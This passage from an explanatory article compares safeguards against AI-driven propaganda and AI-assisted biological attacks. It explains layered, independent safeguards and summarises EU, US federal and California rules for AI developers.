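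Schroeder and colleagues, who warned of AI swarms in *Science*, want to intervene at several points rather than rely on companies' voluntary promises. They propose an observatory where researchers and civil organisations would share evidence of influence operations. Sharing could help because one operation often spreads over several platforms, and each platform has data only on its own part. The observatory would need access to that data, and the public would have to trust it not to monitor ordinary political argument. It is still a proposal, so nobody knows how much it would achieve.

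### Materials and audiences

The biggest difference between the two threats is that a biological attacker needs physical materials, which a few hundred suppliers and a customs service can control without monitoring anyone's opinions. A propagandist needs only people's attention, and a democracy can't restrict access to that without controlling what people read.

A safeguard that lets some attempts through can be good enough against most propaganda, but a biological attack calls for several safeguards in a row. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts. An operator with 1,000 fake accounts would keep 100, which may be too few to dominate a national debate but enough to harass one councillor. If ten people tried to release a pathogen, one would get through, and that may be enough for a disaster.

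A second safeguard helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if they were independent. A chatbot's filter and a DNA supplier's check on orders are fairly close to independent, because fooling the chatbot doesn't help anyone deceive the supplier. Two filters made by the same company are more likely to miss the same request.

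### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act covers both risks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists large-scale harmful manipulation and help with chemical and biological weapons among these risks. The duties apply even if a developer publishes the model's weights. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read, and anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial.

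The United States has no comparable federal law. The new DNA policy puts duties on funded researchers and their suppliers, but not on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Each developer still chooses its own safeguards. The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading claims about safety. This gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, but also to promise less about safety.

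American law does much less about false content, partly because the Constitution protects much false political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. Another California law requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, sound and video, but it doesn't cover text, which was the French network's main product.
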